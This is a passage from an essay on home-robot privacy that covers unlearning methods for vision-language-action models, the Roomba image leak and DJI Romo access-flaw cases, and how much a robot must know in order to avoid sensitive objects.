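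*VLA-Forget* (2026) proposes a method intended to remove specific knowledge from a vision-language-action model on request while preserving the model's other perception and reasoning. The request might be to remove a sensitive object, an unsafe way of using something, or a wrong link between an instruction and an action.

*VLA-Forget* edits all the parts of such a model that can cause unwanted behaviour, because editing only one may not be enough. The behaviour can come from what the vision component memorised, from the link between images and words, or from habits in the part that produces actions. If a designer edits only the vision component, the robot may no longer respond to the sight of a handbag but still have the habit of unzipping things. The robot may still recognise that particular bag if the designer edits only the language and action part.

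*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead addresses the recurring errors robots make when they act on a state of the world that isn't there. Its method permanently changes the model's parameters, so nobody has to correct the robot each time it runs. This is useful for removing a bad habit, but it doesn't necessarily remove any information the robot has about the home.

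In open-ended learning, deleting an experience doesn't delete what the robot went on to learn from it, a problem neither method was designed to handle. Suppose the robot photographs the inside of a bag on Monday, adopts the picture as a goal on Tuesday, and spends Wednesday learning to work zips. Deleting Monday's picture leaves the skill with zips and all the pictures from Wednesday's practice. To undo everything, the designer would need a record of which experiences led to which goals and skills. The cleanest remedy is to restore a copy of the robot from before Monday, but this also erases everything useful it has learned since, and it fails if the picture has already been sent outside the house.

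### Two robot vacuum cleaners

Most documented cases from real homes involve vacuum cleaners, which don't set their own goals. But the cases show how private information gets out once a machine has collected it.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that intimate images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba, including shots of a child and of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media. The magazine's follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), reports that the vacuums were built to record video as they cleaned, and that testers had agreed to let iRobot use it for machine learning. iRobot sent images to the data company Scale AI, and in 2020 gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in them. The workers then shared at least 15 images in online groups where they talked about their jobs.

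The robots collected images, as iRobot intended. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, defended this as necessary for training their object recognition, and the company stressed that the images came from paid data collectors and employees, not customers. But iRobot chose to show the images to workers outside the company, who leaked them. The agreements that testers shared with the magazine never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at personal images. One tester, an IT worker, had understood that people would label the videos but objected to controls that let a contractor export them. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI.

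In the purpose framework, the Roombas were serving the designer's need for training images. Stating that purpose more clearly to the robots would not have helped, because the conflict was between what the company wanted them to collect and what the testers thought they had agreed to. iRobot also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the robot's work area, which left households responsible for keeping the robot from recording what it shouldn't.

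The second case came to light in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted its security token. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the token gave access to live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. Azdoufal did not exploit the flaw and reported it through The Verge. DJI says it has resolved the problem.

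Here too, the vacuums collected what their designers had planned. DroneDJ (2026) reports that DJI's system also stored the maps the vacuums made while cleaning, and that Azdoufal could generate floor plans from them. The failure was in the servers' access checks. Strict storage rules would have protected the maps but not the live pictures, which an intruder could have watched even if the robot stored nothing. Only a vacuum with no camera, or with its camera switched off, would have prevented that.

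Information a home robot collects can reach other people without anyone breaking in. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) discusses home robots as a source of legal evidence. A map that a robot made to navigate around the sofa may later interest someone who wants to know who was at home.

### What a robot has to know in order to keep away

A robot can't avoid fragile things without knowing which things are fragile, and it can't look away from a letter until it has recognised one. To prevent worse harm, it therefore needs some knowledge that people would rather it didn't have, though often less than it first appears. To stop when someone comes within a metre, a robot needs to know how far away the person is, but not their face or name. It can leave a letter alone without reading it, as long as it knows that the object is a letter and where it is.

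A robot can get general knowledge of this kind from other sources. Language models' scores on written injury scenarios suggest that they already encode the facts that glass breaks and that pills are dangerous to small children, so a household robot shouldn't have to smash a glass to learn this. Designers can also let the robot practise with breakable things in simulation. The robot can't learn from either source that a particular chipped mug belonged to somebody's grandmother, but the owner can simply tell it before it damages the mug.

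Relying on outside knowledge moves part of the privacy problem to other homes. A detector has to learn to recognise bags, letters and people from pictures of them, and those pictures may come from filming other households. iRobot, for example, collected its test images to teach its robots to recognise objects.

The robot's list of things to avoid is sensitive too. A map marked "jewellery, do not touch" would be more useful to a burglar than an ordinary floor plan, and the Romo case shows that strangers can obtain such a map. Storing the boundary without the reason would be safer. This works for a drawer because it stays in place, but a guest's handbag moves. The robot has to look for the bag at every visit, so it still needs a camera that might see inside.
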